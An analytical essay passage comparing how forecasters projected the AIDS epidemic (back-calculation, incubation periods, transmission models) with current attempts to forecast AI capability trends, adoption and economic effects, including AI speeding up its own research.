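Forecasters first have to rule out the test itself as the cause of a change in the trend. A series can flatten because the test has run out of difficult tasks, as METR's old suite nearly had by the spring of 2026, and it can jump because a new suite has a different mix of tasks. METR's estimate rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 in the autumn, which is 1.7 doublings in at least seven months and slower than one doubling every 3.6 months. But the February estimate came from the old suite, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the later one came from the new suite, so the comparison is not evidence of a slowdown. When METR changes its tasks, it should run several older models on both versions, just as an agency that rewords a survey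 should ask both the old and new questions for a while.

A forecaster should also refit the curve without the latest year. If the constants change a great deal, the forecast depends on a few points. Bregman and Langmuir's second ratio would have failed this test because it swung between 0.77 and 0.94 from one year to the next. The doubling time of the AI trend has not stayed constant either. It has shortened from seven months to under four since 2024, which is the opposite direction from the AIDS figures. A forecaster who uses a doubling time of 3.6 months is relying on about three years of data.

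Finally, a trend is unlikely to last once whatever has been producing it stops, even if the numbers have not changed yet. Blood banks began screening donors in the spring of 1985, so the projected rise in transfusion cases would eventually end, regardless of recent counts. In AI, the equivalent would be a halt in the growth of computing power for reinforcement learning, or a law that limited it. Time horizons might keep rising for months afterwards as companies released models trained before the change.

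## Estimating what cannot yet be seen

Every AIDS case began with an infection years earlier, but fitting a curve to case counts doesn't take that delay into account. In 1986 two statisticians, Ron Brookmeyer of Johns Hopkins University and Mitchell Gail of the National Cancer Institute, used the delay to forecast cases. A forecaster who knows how many people have fallen ill and how long the illness takes to develop can calculate how many must have caught the virus, including those who still feel well. Most new patients in the next few years will come from those who still feel well, so the forecaster can predict their number without knowing how the virus will spread. The method is called back-calculation, and according to Rothenberg's *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* (1993) it became the standard one for AIDS projections.

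### From cases to infections and back

CDC's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection in the United States* (1987) sets out the calculation in whole years. In symbols:

A(t) = I(t) × f(0) + I(t − 1) × f(1) + I(t − 2) × f(2) + …

A(t) is the number of people diagnosed with AIDS in year t, I(t − x) is the number who caught the virus x years before that, and f(x) is the proportion of infected people who fall ill x years after infection. In words, this year's cases are the sum of all past years' infections, each multiplied by the chance of falling ill after that interval. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, give the version for continuous time, in which the sum becomes an integral:

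A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ I(s) f(t − s) ds

Here s is the date of infection. A comes from doctors' reports, and f comes from studies of patients whose date of infection is roughly known. The forecaster solves for I.

The arithmetic is easiest for a group of people who all caught the virus in the same year. One study that GAO reviewed, published in 1987 and based on 155 people, estimated that 15% of infected people develop AIDS within five years, 24% within six and 31% within seven. Suppose doctors have diagnosed AIDS in 1,000 people from the group by the end of the sixth year. This implies that the group had about 4,200 members (1,000 / 0.24). By the end of the seventh year, 31% of them, or about 1,290, should have developed AIDS, so the forecast for that year is about 290 new cases.

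If illness came sooner, the same 1,000 cases would imply a much smaller group. With a median incubation period of 4.3 years, about 75% of infected people might be ill after six years and 85% after seven. The group would then have had 1,333 members, with 133 new cases in the seventh year. Only 333 would still be well after six years, compared with nearly 3,200 under the slower schedule.

In a real epidemic people catch the virus every year, so the forecaster has to separate the cases by year of infection. In a hypothetical example, nobody falls ill in the year of infection or the next, 5% fall ill two years after infection, 10% after three, 15% after four, 15% after five and 10% after six. Doctors report 50 cases in year 3 of the epidemic, 200 in year 4 and 500 in year 5.

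1. The 50 cases in year 3 can only come from infections in year 1, so 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 people caught the virus that year.
2. In year 4 those 1,000 people produce another 100 cases. The other 100 come from infections in year 2, so there were 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 of those.
3. In year 5 the first group produces 150 cases and the second 200. The remaining 150 imply 3,000 infections in year 3.

We use the same percentages to forecast future cases. In year 6, these three groups should produce 150, 300 and 300 cases, a total of 750.

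Solving year by year is very sensitive to small errors. If doctors had reported 210 cases in year 4 instead of 200, step 2 would give 2,200 infections instead of 2,000, and step 3 would give 2,600 instead of 3,000. Real case counts contain many such errors. Sun and colleagues call this an ill-posed problem.

Statisticians therefore rarely solve for each year separately. Brookmeyer and Gail treated the total number of people infected as an unknown, N. Each infected person had either been diagnosed in one of the observed periods or not yet been diagnosed. They then looked for the N and the infection curve that made the observed counts most probable. Others assume a formula for the curve, or penalise curves that fluctuate sharply. All these methods make the estimate more stable by assuming something about the shape of the infection curve.

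### A forecast of 121,000

Brookmeyer and Gail's best estimate in 1986 was 121,000 American AIDS cases by the end of 1991. The actual number was nearly twice that. According to the 1992 estimate used earlier, about 237,000 people diagnosed through 1991 would eventually appear in the CDC's reports. The running total passed 121,000 during 1989.

The statisticians had called their figure the "minimum size" of the epidemic because they assumed that nobody would catch the virus after 1985. Back-calculation cannot estimate future infections, so a forecaster has to add them by another method or leave them out. Jeffrey Harris, who published a back-calculation in 1987, estimated that later infections would add about 30,000 cases by the spring of 1991. Adding those to the 121,000 would have made up only about a quarter of the shortfall.

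The assumed incubation period was probably a bigger cause. Using the studies available in 1986, Brookmeyer and Gail had estimated a median of 4.3 years among infected people who would eventually develop AIDS. If incubation is short, most infected people have already fallen ill and few cases are still to come. When the two repeated the exercise in 1988 with medians of up to eight years, the forecasts rose. Brookmeyer and Damiano then used newer incubation studies to forecast well over 200,000 cases by the end of 1991. By the 1989 CDC workshop, most of the analysts were using a median of about ten years.

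Early studies underestimated the incubation period of AIDS because the slow cases had not happened yet, a problem that statisticians call right censoring and that affects any new phenomenon. Doctors had known about AIDS only since 1981, so a researcher working in 1985 could find people who had fallen ill two to five years after infection, but not those who would fall ill after twelve. It was also hard to tell when most patients had caught the virus. People infected by a single blood transfusion were the exception, and one widely used 1986 study analysed 83 of them who had developed AIDS.

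That study corrected for the missing slow cases. It estimated a mean incubation period of 4.5 years, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 to 14.2. The later figure of about ten years lies well inside that interval, but a forecaster who used only the central estimate would have assumed a period less than half as long. Brookmeyer varied the incubation period in 1986, and one variation gave a forecast as low as 84,000. He told GAO that this was a sensitivity exercise and that he never meant it as a plausible forecast.

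A forecast's accuracy did not depend only on the median incubation period it assumed. Harris used 5.5 years, still much too short, and forecast 295,000 cases by the end of 1991, which was about a quarter too high. Rothenberg compares the range of back-calculation forecasts for 1991, from 84,000 to 295,000, with the 230,941 cases that the CDC had on record by 1993 and an adjusted total of 272,510. Both totals fall within the range, but its top is three and a half times its bottom, so it is of little help to a hospital planner.

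Back-calculation did better once the incubation studies improved. In 1991 Brookmeyer forecast that new cases would stay on a plateau through 1995. Diagnoses under the 1987 definition of AIDS rose by only 1% between 1991 and 1992, whereas the Coolfont curve was still climbing steeply in its final year. A method that works from past infections can predict a levelling-off before the case counts show one, because it can detect that the groups now reaching the stage of infection when illness usually begins are no longer growing.

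Even then, statisticians doubted how precise the results could be. *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period* (Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, 1991) found that the incubation distribution probably differs between groups, by enough to change the estimated infections greatly. Good studies existed mainly for gay men, so the estimates were least reliable for women, heterosexuals and people who injected drugs. AZT also lengthened the incubation period from 1987, so f was changing. *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation* (Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, 1992) concluded that it was hard to put meaningful error bounds on the results.

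### The years that case counts cannot show

A longer incubation period also means that case reports miss more of the recent infections. In the example with 50, 200 and 500 cases, the reports contain no information about infections in years 4 and 5, because nobody falls ill that soon. Transmission may have stopped after year 3, or another 4,000 people may have caught the virus in year 4 and 5,000 in year 5. The table shows what each possibility implies.

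| Year | Cases if infections stopped after year 3 | Cases if infections kept growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | 750 | 950 |
| 7 | 850 | 1,500 |

The two forecasts differ by about a quarter for next year and by three quarters for the year after. This is why back-calculation could give usable short-term projections of AIDS cases even though the current state of the epidemic remained almost unknown.

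In 1987, CDC analysts fitted three formulas for the infection curve to the same case counts, each with a fast, a medium and a slow rate of progression to AIDS. Their estimates of the number of Americans infected by the end of that year ranged from 276,000 to 1.75 million. Even with the medium rate alone, the estimates ranged from 420,000 to 1.65 million, depending on the formula.

Researchers could rule out the logistic formula because it implied that nearly everyone who would ever catch the virus had done so by 1984, and doctors were still finding new infections. The other two formulas matched the case counts well, and their curves were similar at first but diverged quickly after 1984. One assumed a closed group at risk, in which infection slows as the people at highest risk catch the virus first, while the other assumed an unlimited supply of people to infect.

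Infections from blood transfusion showed that neither assumption was safe. An analyst who applied the unlimited formula to transfusion cases in 1987 would have estimated that HIV was spreading rapidly through the blood supply after 1984, although blood banks had been screening donors since 1985. The closed formula would have been falsely reassuring if applied in 1985, before screening began. Analysts could not tell from the case counts which formula fitted, because screening had reduced infections too recently to affect the counts.

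The economist Joel Hay, who took part in the 1989 workshop, produced a more extreme result. According to the statistical appendix by Karon and colleagues, his back-calculation implied only about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 through 1988. Bosh and colleagues now estimate more than 84,000 in each of those years, which adds up to about 25 times Hay's total. The CDC did not accept his figure because repeated blood tests of serving soldiers pointed to far more infections. It instead used an alternative analysis in which Hay assumed 50,000 infections over the three years, still only a fifth of the later estimate.

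When the data contain no information about recent infections, the estimate of them depends on the rule the statistician chose for smoothing the curve. *An Application of the Backcalculation Method to Estimate Past HIV Infection Rates* (Ong, Quah and Low, 1998) illustrates this with Malaysia. By August 1996 the country had recorded 384 AIDS cases, from which the backcalculation program estimated 41,648 infections. Monthly AIDS reports had varied between 5 and 32 since the start of 1995, yet the estimated number of new infections rises by the same 5.8% month after month. That regularity almost certainly came from the smoothing rule. About 28,600 of the estimated infections, more than two thirds, date from after January 1995, and hardly anyone infected that recently could have developed AIDS by the end of the data.

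The 95% confidence interval around the Malaysian total extended 3% on either side. Ong and colleagues explain that it covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the incubation period and the other inputs were known exactly. These inputs were not known exactly, and the incubation period came mainly from studies of gay men, whereas most Malaysians with HIV were people who injected drugs.

The same problem hid the peak in American infections in 1984 and 1985, when about 130,400 people a year caught the virus. The Coolfont meeting took place only months later, when almost none of them had fallen ill. Even a back-calculation with the right incubation period could not have detected the peak from the cases available then. Bosh and colleagues also used a form of back-calculation for those years, but they had reports that reached the CDC up to June 2007.

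Infections among people who injected drugs peaked at 34,500 a year between 1988 and 1990, after the national total had fallen by more than a third from its 1985 peak. Even a forecaster who had known about the national peak at the time might have wrongly concluded that infections had peaked in every group.

By 1987, blood tests had already provided some evidence of the decline. Researchers had been repeatedly testing eight groups of gay and bisexual men, and the data the CDC collected showed that the rate of new infection was falling. This evidence had its own biases, since the men had volunteered for studies. But the tests could detect new infections before the men fell ill, and the CDC concluded that nothing could substitute for them.

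### What is hidden in AI

AI also has stages that a forecaster cannot see by looking at its effects. A company builds a capable model before releasing it, people can buy the model before they use it, and they use it before their firm's output changes.

The delay before a model's release usually lasts weeks or months, which hardly matters to a forecast of national output. But a model can have effects before it is released. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR concluded it was doing at Anthropic in October 2026, an unreleased model is already helping to build its successor. Similarly, people who felt well were passing on HIV years before they were counted as AIDS cases.

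Adoption takes longer. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and three years later the Census Bureau's survey of American firms found that no more than a fifth were using AI. Surveys of workers give higher figures, but neither kind of survey distinguishes a firm that has reorganised a department around AI from one where an employee occasionally uses it to draft an email.

The delay from use to output is the least well measured. Economists who expect it to be long usually cite electricity. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American cities had central power stations from the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in factories until about 1920. He added that manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they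 gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building to suit the work.

Accounting also delays measured gains, an effect the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time redesigning their work around it. Productivity statistics count that time as an input but mostly omit the improved organisation that results. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises faster than actual productivity.

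METR's two trials with programmers look a little like the start of a J-curve. AI slowed developers down in the first trial and seemed to speed up those who returned for the second. The returning developers may have learned to use the tools, which would be a delay of the kind David described. But the tools had also improved, and the results don't show whether the apparent speedup came from learning or from better software.

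The electricity argument has a weakness as a guide to forecasting, because it starts from a technology known to have succeeded. Technologies that never became important also had weak effects in their early years, but histories of delayed gains leave them out. A forecaster can blame delay for every disappointing figure indefinitely. AIDS researchers had much stronger grounds for raising their estimates of the incubation period, because they had followed infected people for longer and seen when they fell ill.

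AI may also need less time than electricity did, because it runs on computers that firms already own and an improved model reaches existing users without rewiring. The weak effects may instead reflect weak abilities, as Epoch AI's trials on its own work suggest. If those results are typical, firms have yet to get a large gain, rather than having one that is slow to show up.

### One set of figures, two eventual effects

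We can write an equation for AI in the same form as the one for AIDS. The gain in output visible in a given year is a sum over all past years. Each past year contributes the amount of work that began using AI then, multiplied by the share of the gain that has appeared since and by the eventual gain from using AI. The AIDS forecasters had a rough idea of the delay between infection and AIDS, and wanted to estimate the number of infections. AI forecasters have a rough history of adoption from surveys, but they don't know how long the gains take to appear or how large they will eventually be.

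Suppose that 2% of a country's work starts to use AI in year 1, another 4% in year 2, 8% in year 3 and 16% in year 4, after which adoption stops at 30%. Consider two possibilities:

- With a short lag, AI eventually raises the output of that work by 3%. Of this gain, 20% is visible in the year of adoption, 60% a year later, 90% after two years and all of it after three.
- With a long lag, AI eventually raises output by 20%. Only 2% of the gain is visible in the year of adoption, then 6%, 15%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 85% and, after seven years, all of it.

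The numbers are invented. The table gives the resulting gain in the country's total output.

| Year | Work newly using AI | Gain with a short lag | Gain with a long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| 5 | none | 0.68% | 0.87% |
| 6 | none | 0.85% | 1.64% |
| 7 | none | 0.90% | 2.66% |
| Eventually | | 0.90% | 6.00% |

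For four years the two columns differ by at most 0.03 percentage points. Statistical agencies routinely revise a year's growth by more than that. An economist in year 4 who sees a gain of 0.4% cannot tell from the total whether AI will eventually add less than 1% to output or 6%.

The columns match because adoption is doubling every year. When the number of users grows this fast, most are always new, so a longer lag shrinks the visible gain by roughly the same factor each year, and a larger eventual gain can offset that almost exactly. More years of data do not help much while the doubling continues. If AI had spread to another 32% of work in year 5, the gains that year would have been 0.88% and 1.00%, still nearly the same. The columns separate when adoption slows, because new users then make up a smaller share of the total.

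The United States may be approaching that point. In the Census Bureau's surveys, the share of firms using AI grew fast in the year to September 2025 but changed little in the months after the question was reworded. If use is levelling off, output figures from the next few years will be better evidence of the lag than those from the last few. But the survey would record no change for a firm that answered yes in both 2025 and 2026, even if it was using AI for ten times as much work in 2026.

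### Data that would separate a short lag from a long one

The most useful information would be the date on which each firm began to use AI. In year 4 of the example, firms that had just started would be producing 0.6% more with the short lag and 0.4% more with the long one, a difference too small to help. Firms that started in year 1 would be producing 3% more with the short lag and 6% more with the long one. Their recent growth would differ even more clearly, because over the last year their gain would have risen from 2.7% to 3% with the short lag and from 3% to 6% with the long one.

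A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI now cannot show how long the gains take to appear. Statisticians would have to follow the same firms for years, link their answers to revenue and payroll records, and keep firms that gave up on AI in the sample. The press will hear first about firms that gained quickly from AI, just as doctors could first study the AIDS patients who fell ill quickly after infection. Averaging these early successes will make the lag look too short and may make the gain look too large.

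Firms that adopted AI early may also be better managed than later adopters and growing faster anyway, and they started on weaker models. A large company could deal with both problems by giving AI to some randomly chosen offices a year before the others. Once all the offices had AI, they would be using the same model, and the only systematic difference would be how long they had used it. The lag would be long if the offices with an extra year kept pulling ahead, and short if the newcomers caught up within months.

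Forecasters could also look for signs that appear before output changes. AIDS researchers eventually had one in the CD4 count, which falls gradually after infection. Sun and colleagues describe methods that use a patient's first CD4 count to estimate how long ago the infection happened, without waiting for AIDS to develop. A firm's equivalent might be the share of its procedures that managers have rewritten around AI, or the hours its staff spend on the redesign. If AI will bring a large gain after a long lag, there should be a lot of this activity now, even where output has barely changed. If managers have handed out subscriptions and changed nothing else, David's account of the factories gives little reason to expect a surge later.

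Nobody yet knows how to calibrate an equivalent of the CD4 count for firms. For HIV, researchers had to follow infected people until they developed AIDS before they could translate a given count into years. By the end of 2026, no firm had used ChatGPT or its successors for much more than four years. If the true lag is ten years, any estimate made from those firms today is subject to the same censoring that produced the figure of 4.3 years in 1986. A forecaster who must use such an estimate should calculate the eventual effect under both the most likely lag and the longest lag the data allow, and publish both results.

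## Modelling how it spreads

Back-calculation starts from people who have already caught the virus, so it cannot predict how many more will. Forecasting new infections requires a transmission model, which calculates them from contacts between infected and uninfected people. In the 1980s modellers understood the mathematics of transmission but had almost no data on sexual behaviour or needle sharing. People who now model the spread of AI, or the effect of AI on its own development, are in much the same position.

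### From one infection to the next

The best-known early analysis for HIV is May and Anderson (1987), in *Transmission dynamics of HIV infection*. In a longer paper, *The transmission dynamics of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)* (1988), May and Anderson multiplied three quantities:

- β, the chance that an infected person infects any one partner
- c, the number of new partners a person has in a year
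- D, the number of years for which an infected person is infectious

The product, R₀ = β × c × D, is the reproduction number, or how many people one infected person infects when nobody else has the virus yet. The epidemic grows if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

For gay men in large Western cities, studies suggested a β of about 0.1, around ten new partners a year and an infectious period of perhaps eight years, which gives an R₀ of 8. Each infected man would infect about one other a year, and one infected man in eight would fall ill each year. Infections would grow at 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 a year, doubling every nine or ten months. Epidemiologists had observed early doubling times of six months to a year in this group. The agreement was encouraging because the figures for behaviour and growth came from separate studies.

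### Why the average number of partners misleads

This calculation assumes that everyone has the same number of partners. In reality, a person with 20 partners a year is ten times as likely to catch the virus as a person with two, and then passes it on to ten times as many people. May and Anderson showed that the right value of c is therefore the mean number of partners plus the variance divided by the mean:

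c = m + σ²/m

Suppose that out of every 21 people, 20 have one new partner a year and one has 22. The mean is 42 / 21 = 2 and the variance is 20, so c = 2 + 20/2 = 12, six times the mean. If β is 0.1 and people are infectious for four years, R₀ is 4.8, but a modeller who used the mean would get 0.8 and predict that the infection would die out.

In the IMA's *Urban Maths World AIDS Day 2018* (2018), Graham Medley, who worked on these models, singled out this result as important. Splitting people by number of partners also made the model so complex that it had to run on Imperial College's mainframe.

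When some people have many more partners than others, an epidemic starts faster but infects fewer people in the end. The most active people catch the virus early, and it then has to spread among people with few partners. In the simplest model, where everyone behaves alike, an R₀ of 1.4 is enough to infect half the population. By the late 1980s about half of gay men in some American cities had HIV, and May and Anderson concluded that R₀ must have been 5 or more, given how uneven surveys had found behaviour to be.

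The same effect helps explain why American AIDS cases never grew exponentially for long. *AIDS and a risk-based model* (1989), from the Los Alamos laboratory, points out that a model in which everyone is equally at risk produces exponential growth at the start. The Los Alamos group found that total cases had instead grown roughly as the cube of time. Under cubic growth each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, close to the 20% in the figures Morgan and Curran had used for Coolfont. The Coolfont forecasters extended the slowdown without the explanation that a transmission model can provide.

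### Whether an epidemic stays within a group

Mixing between groups matters as much as the number of partners. In a hypothetical country, each infected person in a small high-risk group infects three others in the group, and each infected person outside it infects 0.5 others outside. If the groups never mix, the epidemic stays within the high-risk group. If every 1,000 infected people in the group also infect 200 outsiders, those 200 infect another 100, who infect 50, and so on, for a total of 400. The outside epidemic would die out without new infections from the high-risk group. If each infected outsider infected 1.2 others instead of 0.5, a single introduction could start an epidemic that would continue without the high-risk group.

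The crucial question for rich countries in the 1980s was whether R₀ among heterosexuals was above 1, and the evidence left it open. In a 1986 British survey, heterosexuals averaged 0.91 partners a year, against 8.7 for gay men. A study of married couples in which a blood transfusion had infected one partner found HIV in 2 of the 25 husbands at risk and 10 of the 55 wives, so β was about 0.1 from women to men and 0.2 from men to women. With β at 0.15 and eight infectious years, R₀ is 1.1. Allowing for uneven behaviour roughly doubles it to 2.2, if the standard deviation of partners per year was about as large as the mean. But blood tests suggested that people were highly infectious only for about a year after infection and a year before AIDS, and two infectious years instead of eight would reduce R₀ from 2.2 to 0.55.

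Worry about a general heterosexual epidemic was therefore reasonable, but some public claims went far beyond any model. In February 1987 the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey told viewers that research projected that one in five heterosexuals could be dead of AIDS within three years. At the time, fewer than about one in 5,000 American military applicants without a known risk factor had HIV. No general epidemic followed in the United States or western Europe, and gay and bisexual men still accounted for most new American infections in 2019.

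Some modellers made the opposite mistake and assumed that HIV would stay inside the high-risk groups and soon run out of people to infect. Marc Artzrouni, whose 1988 forecast GAO reviewed, made the rate of new infection fall as the total number infected rose. In his model, American infections peaked in 1983, only a year or two too early. New infections then dwindled in the model, but they actually continued at about 84,000 a year. His best estimate for AIDS cases by the end of 1991 was 159,000, a third below the number eventually reported.

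GAO thought it was implausible to rule out heterosexual spread, especially in minority communities. By July 1988 doctors had reported about 1,100 AIDS cases in people whose heterosexual partner injected drugs. Of these patients, 77% were women, most of them Black or Hispanic. Like the 400 people in the example, they were part of chains of infection leading out of a high-risk group.

Artzrouni's approach was further off in Europe. Artzrouni and Heilig (1989), in *Projections of the HIV/AIDS Epidemic for Homosexual/Bisexual Men and Intravenous Drug Users*, fitted a logistic curve to infections in five countries. Their curve for Spanish drug users puts new infections at 6,695 in 1986, 21 in 1990 and none from 1993. It implies 1,622 AIDS cases among them in 1994 (95% confidence interval 1,483 to 1,760). Spain diagnosed more than 7,000 people with AIDS that year, about two thirds of them drug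 users. Spain had just widened its definition of AIDS, which explains part of this threefold gap, but hardly all of it.

The curves had matched past cases almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation a model explains) above 0.99 in every country. Despite this close fit, the predicted number of infections more than doubled when Artzrouni and Heilig assumed a median incubation period of 12 years instead of eight.

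### Global and South African forecasts

Africa's epidemic was mostly heterosexual from the start, and forecasters were more likely to underestimate it. In December 2000 UNAIDS reported that 36.1 million people worldwide were living with HIV, more than 50% above the number that the World Health Organization's Global Programme on AIDS had projected in 1991.

The size of the error depends on the count used to judge it. The UNAIDS comparison implies that the projection was at most about 24 million, a third below 36.1 million. But after its 2007 revision, UNAIDS put the number for 2001 at only 29 million, which makes 24 million about a sixth too low. The underestimate was perhaps much smaller than it had seemed.

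Such projections were hardest to make in southern Africa, because the epidemic there had barely begun in 1990. *Modelling the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) epidemic* (Geffen and Welte, 2018) reviews the South African models. The first serious national one, by Padayachee and Schall, estimated that between 45,000 and 63,000 Black adults had HIV at the end of 1989, and that the number would rise sevenfold in two years, to between 317,000 and 446,000. The modellers warned that their forecasts were tentative, since much of the data came from clinics and blood donors.

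Later models erred in both directions. Groeneveld and Padayachee simulated individuals, assuming how many partners they had and how often they had contact, and projected that 5.7 million South Africans would have HIV by 2000. The best current estimate is 3.3 million. Brophy adapted a World Bank model, guessed inputs such as the number of sexual partners and condom use, and tuned the model to match Padayachee and Schall's middle estimate for 1990. The bleakest of the three scenarios projected that 1.9 million Black adults would have HIV in 2000, but the actual number was about 3 million.

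Doyle and Millar's model for the insurer Metropolitan Life did better on the points that Geffen and Welte could check. It divided adults into four groups, from people at no risk to sex workers and others with many partners. Doyle predicted that AIDS would kill many young adults and slow population growth without shrinking the population, neither of which was obvious in the early 1990s. Many later South African models kept the four groups. Roughly describing who was at risk seems to have been more useful than giving precise-looking figures for each person's behaviour.

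### The most complete models had the weakest evidence

When GAO compared the 13 American forecasts, it distinguished two kinds of simulation. Macro-level modellers assume a course for the whole epidemic, such as the year infections peak. Micro-level modellers simulate individual behaviour and derive the epidemic's course from it. GAO then rated how well evidence supported the inputs to each type of model.

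| Type of model | What the modeller represents | GAO's rating of the evidence | Best estimates for cases through 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The trend in reported cases | High | 200,000–325,000 |
| Back-calculation | Past infections and the incubation period | Medium/high | 120,000–295,000 |
| Macro-level simulation | An assumed course of infection, past and future | Medium/low | 160,000–400,000 |
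| Micro-level simulation | Risk groups, behaviour, transmission and mixing | Low | About 250,000 |

Plumley and a team led by Cardell and Kanouse each built a micro-level model of how AIDS spreads. To estimate the number of gay men, the modellers relied mainly on Alfred Kinsey's 1948 study, which did not use a random sample. One model used a figure of 1.2 million drug users who shared needles, which was based on flawed estimates of heroin use and almost no data on sharing. Plumley assumed that people never had risky contact with anyone of another race, while Cardell and Kanouse's team limited contacts by age and place instead.

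The ratings did not match the forecasts' accuracy. The two models with the weakest evidence both gave about 250,000 cases, 5% above the 237,000 eventually reported and closer than most of the others. The modellers had adjusted their guesses until the output matched past cases, and most people who would develop AIDS by 1991 already had the virus. A forecast for 1991 therefore hardly tested what the models implied about transmission. Plumley pointed out that if he had set the chance of transmission too high, the adjustment would automatically have made risky behaviour too rare in the model.

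Cardell and Kanouse's model put the number of infected Americans at about 800,000 at the end of 1987, growing by 20% a year, which meant about 160,000 new infections in 1988. Bosh and colleagues later estimated that there were about 84,000. The model was nearly right about the number of AIDS cases in 1991, but it overestimated the rate at which HIV was spreading when it was built by about a factor of two.

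The National Academies' *Understanding the Course of the Epidemic* (1988) explains that models can describe the present accurately and still give widely different forecasts, and that nobody could tell at the time which were correct. It recommends collecting better data on behaviour. The models are useful partly because they show which data are missing.

### AI adoption as a kind of contagion

Marketing researchers have long used a model of how new products spread that closely resembles the simplest infection model. Frank Bass published it in 1969. In any year, someone who has not yet adopted a product has a probability p + qF of adopting it, where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have. Outside influences such as advertising determine p, and imitation of existing users determines q. If p is zero, the equation is the same as for an infection from which nobody recovers, with q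 in place of β × c.

A 1990 review of 213 applications of the Bass diffusion model found average values of 0.03 for p, the coefficient of innovation, and 0.38 for q, the coefficient of imitation. Fitting the model also requires estimating a ceiling, the share of people or firms that will ever adopt, which is difficult early on. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that fitted ceilings tend to be close to the level adoption has already reached.

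In Eurostat's survey of European firms with at least ten employees, which lists eight AI technologies, 8.0% used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. Of the firms not yet using AI, 6.0% adopted it in the year to 2024 and 7.5% in the year to 2025. If every firm will eventually adopt AI, these two rates imply that p is 0.037 and q is 0.28, within the ordinary range for new products. If only 40% of firms ever will, p is 0.065 and q is 0.53. Both versions fit the three observations exactly, so these data cannot show how many firms will eventually adopt AI.

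| Year | If all firms eventually adopt | If 40% eventually adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (observed) | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 27% |
| 2027 | 36% | 32% |
| 2028 | 45% | 36% |
| 2030 | 62% | 39% |

The forecasts agree to within a percentage point for 2026 and differ by 23 points for 2030. The American figures don't show which forecast is right either. The Census Bureau's measure stayed between 17% and 20% from late 2025 to early May 2026. This apparent plateau is weak evidence of a low ceiling, because the model adds only about three points in five months even with the European values and a ceiling of 100%.

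The European average also hides large differences. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5% of Romanian ones. Across Europe, 55% of large firms used it and 17% of small ones did. Occupations differ even more. In February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index found that 37% of conversations with its Claude models concerned software and mathematical work, a field that employs 3.4% of American workers. The index covers only one company's users, and programmers favour Claude, but the pattern resembles the uneven numbers of sexual partners in the AIDS epidemic. A small, very active group drives early growth, so that growth is a poor guide to how far AI use will eventually spread.

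Products also spread differently from viruses. A non-user may adopt AI without imitating anyone, because a supplier has added it to software their firm already uses. AI improves every few months, so the ceiling on adoption can rise. And counting adopters does not measure how much they use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share of working-age American adults who used generative AI rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 54.6% a year later. The share of working hours spent using it rose proportionally faster, from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025.

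### The case for slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest argument that AI will spread slowly, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products from them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change, so better models do little to speed it up. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medicine, they expect use to lag the technology by decades. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

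Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied for that group in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He wrote that many professionals, including doctors, had started consulting chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide. More importantly, he argued, an AI that improves AI does not need to spread through the economy first. It only needs to be useful in the few companies that build it, and they have every reason to adopt it at once.

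The first reply is partly right, since the survey of workers shows use rising quickly without much formal reorganisation. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about changes like a hospital handing over diagnosis, which is far from a doctor asking a chatbot a question. The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on diffusion. Members of the two camps later published a joint statement agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of general intelligence, and that such an intelligence would not be normal if it arrived and was deployed soon. Their remaining disagreement is largely about AI research and cannot be settled with an adoption curve.

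### Simulating AI that improves AI

Models of AI speeding up its own development contain a number that works much like R₀. Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, call it r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and define it as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, better software means more research effort, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

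Davidson and Houlden treat any value from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, with a median of 1.2. The table shows how long software would take to become a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling took four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 6,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 18 years |
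| 1.0 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years 1 month |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 10 months |

Nobody expects software to take 6,000 years to improve that much, because companies would also add chips and people. But the feedback could matter enormously or hardly at all within the range its advocates consider plausible. No real process can go on like this indefinitely, since software must eventually approach some limit of efficiency.

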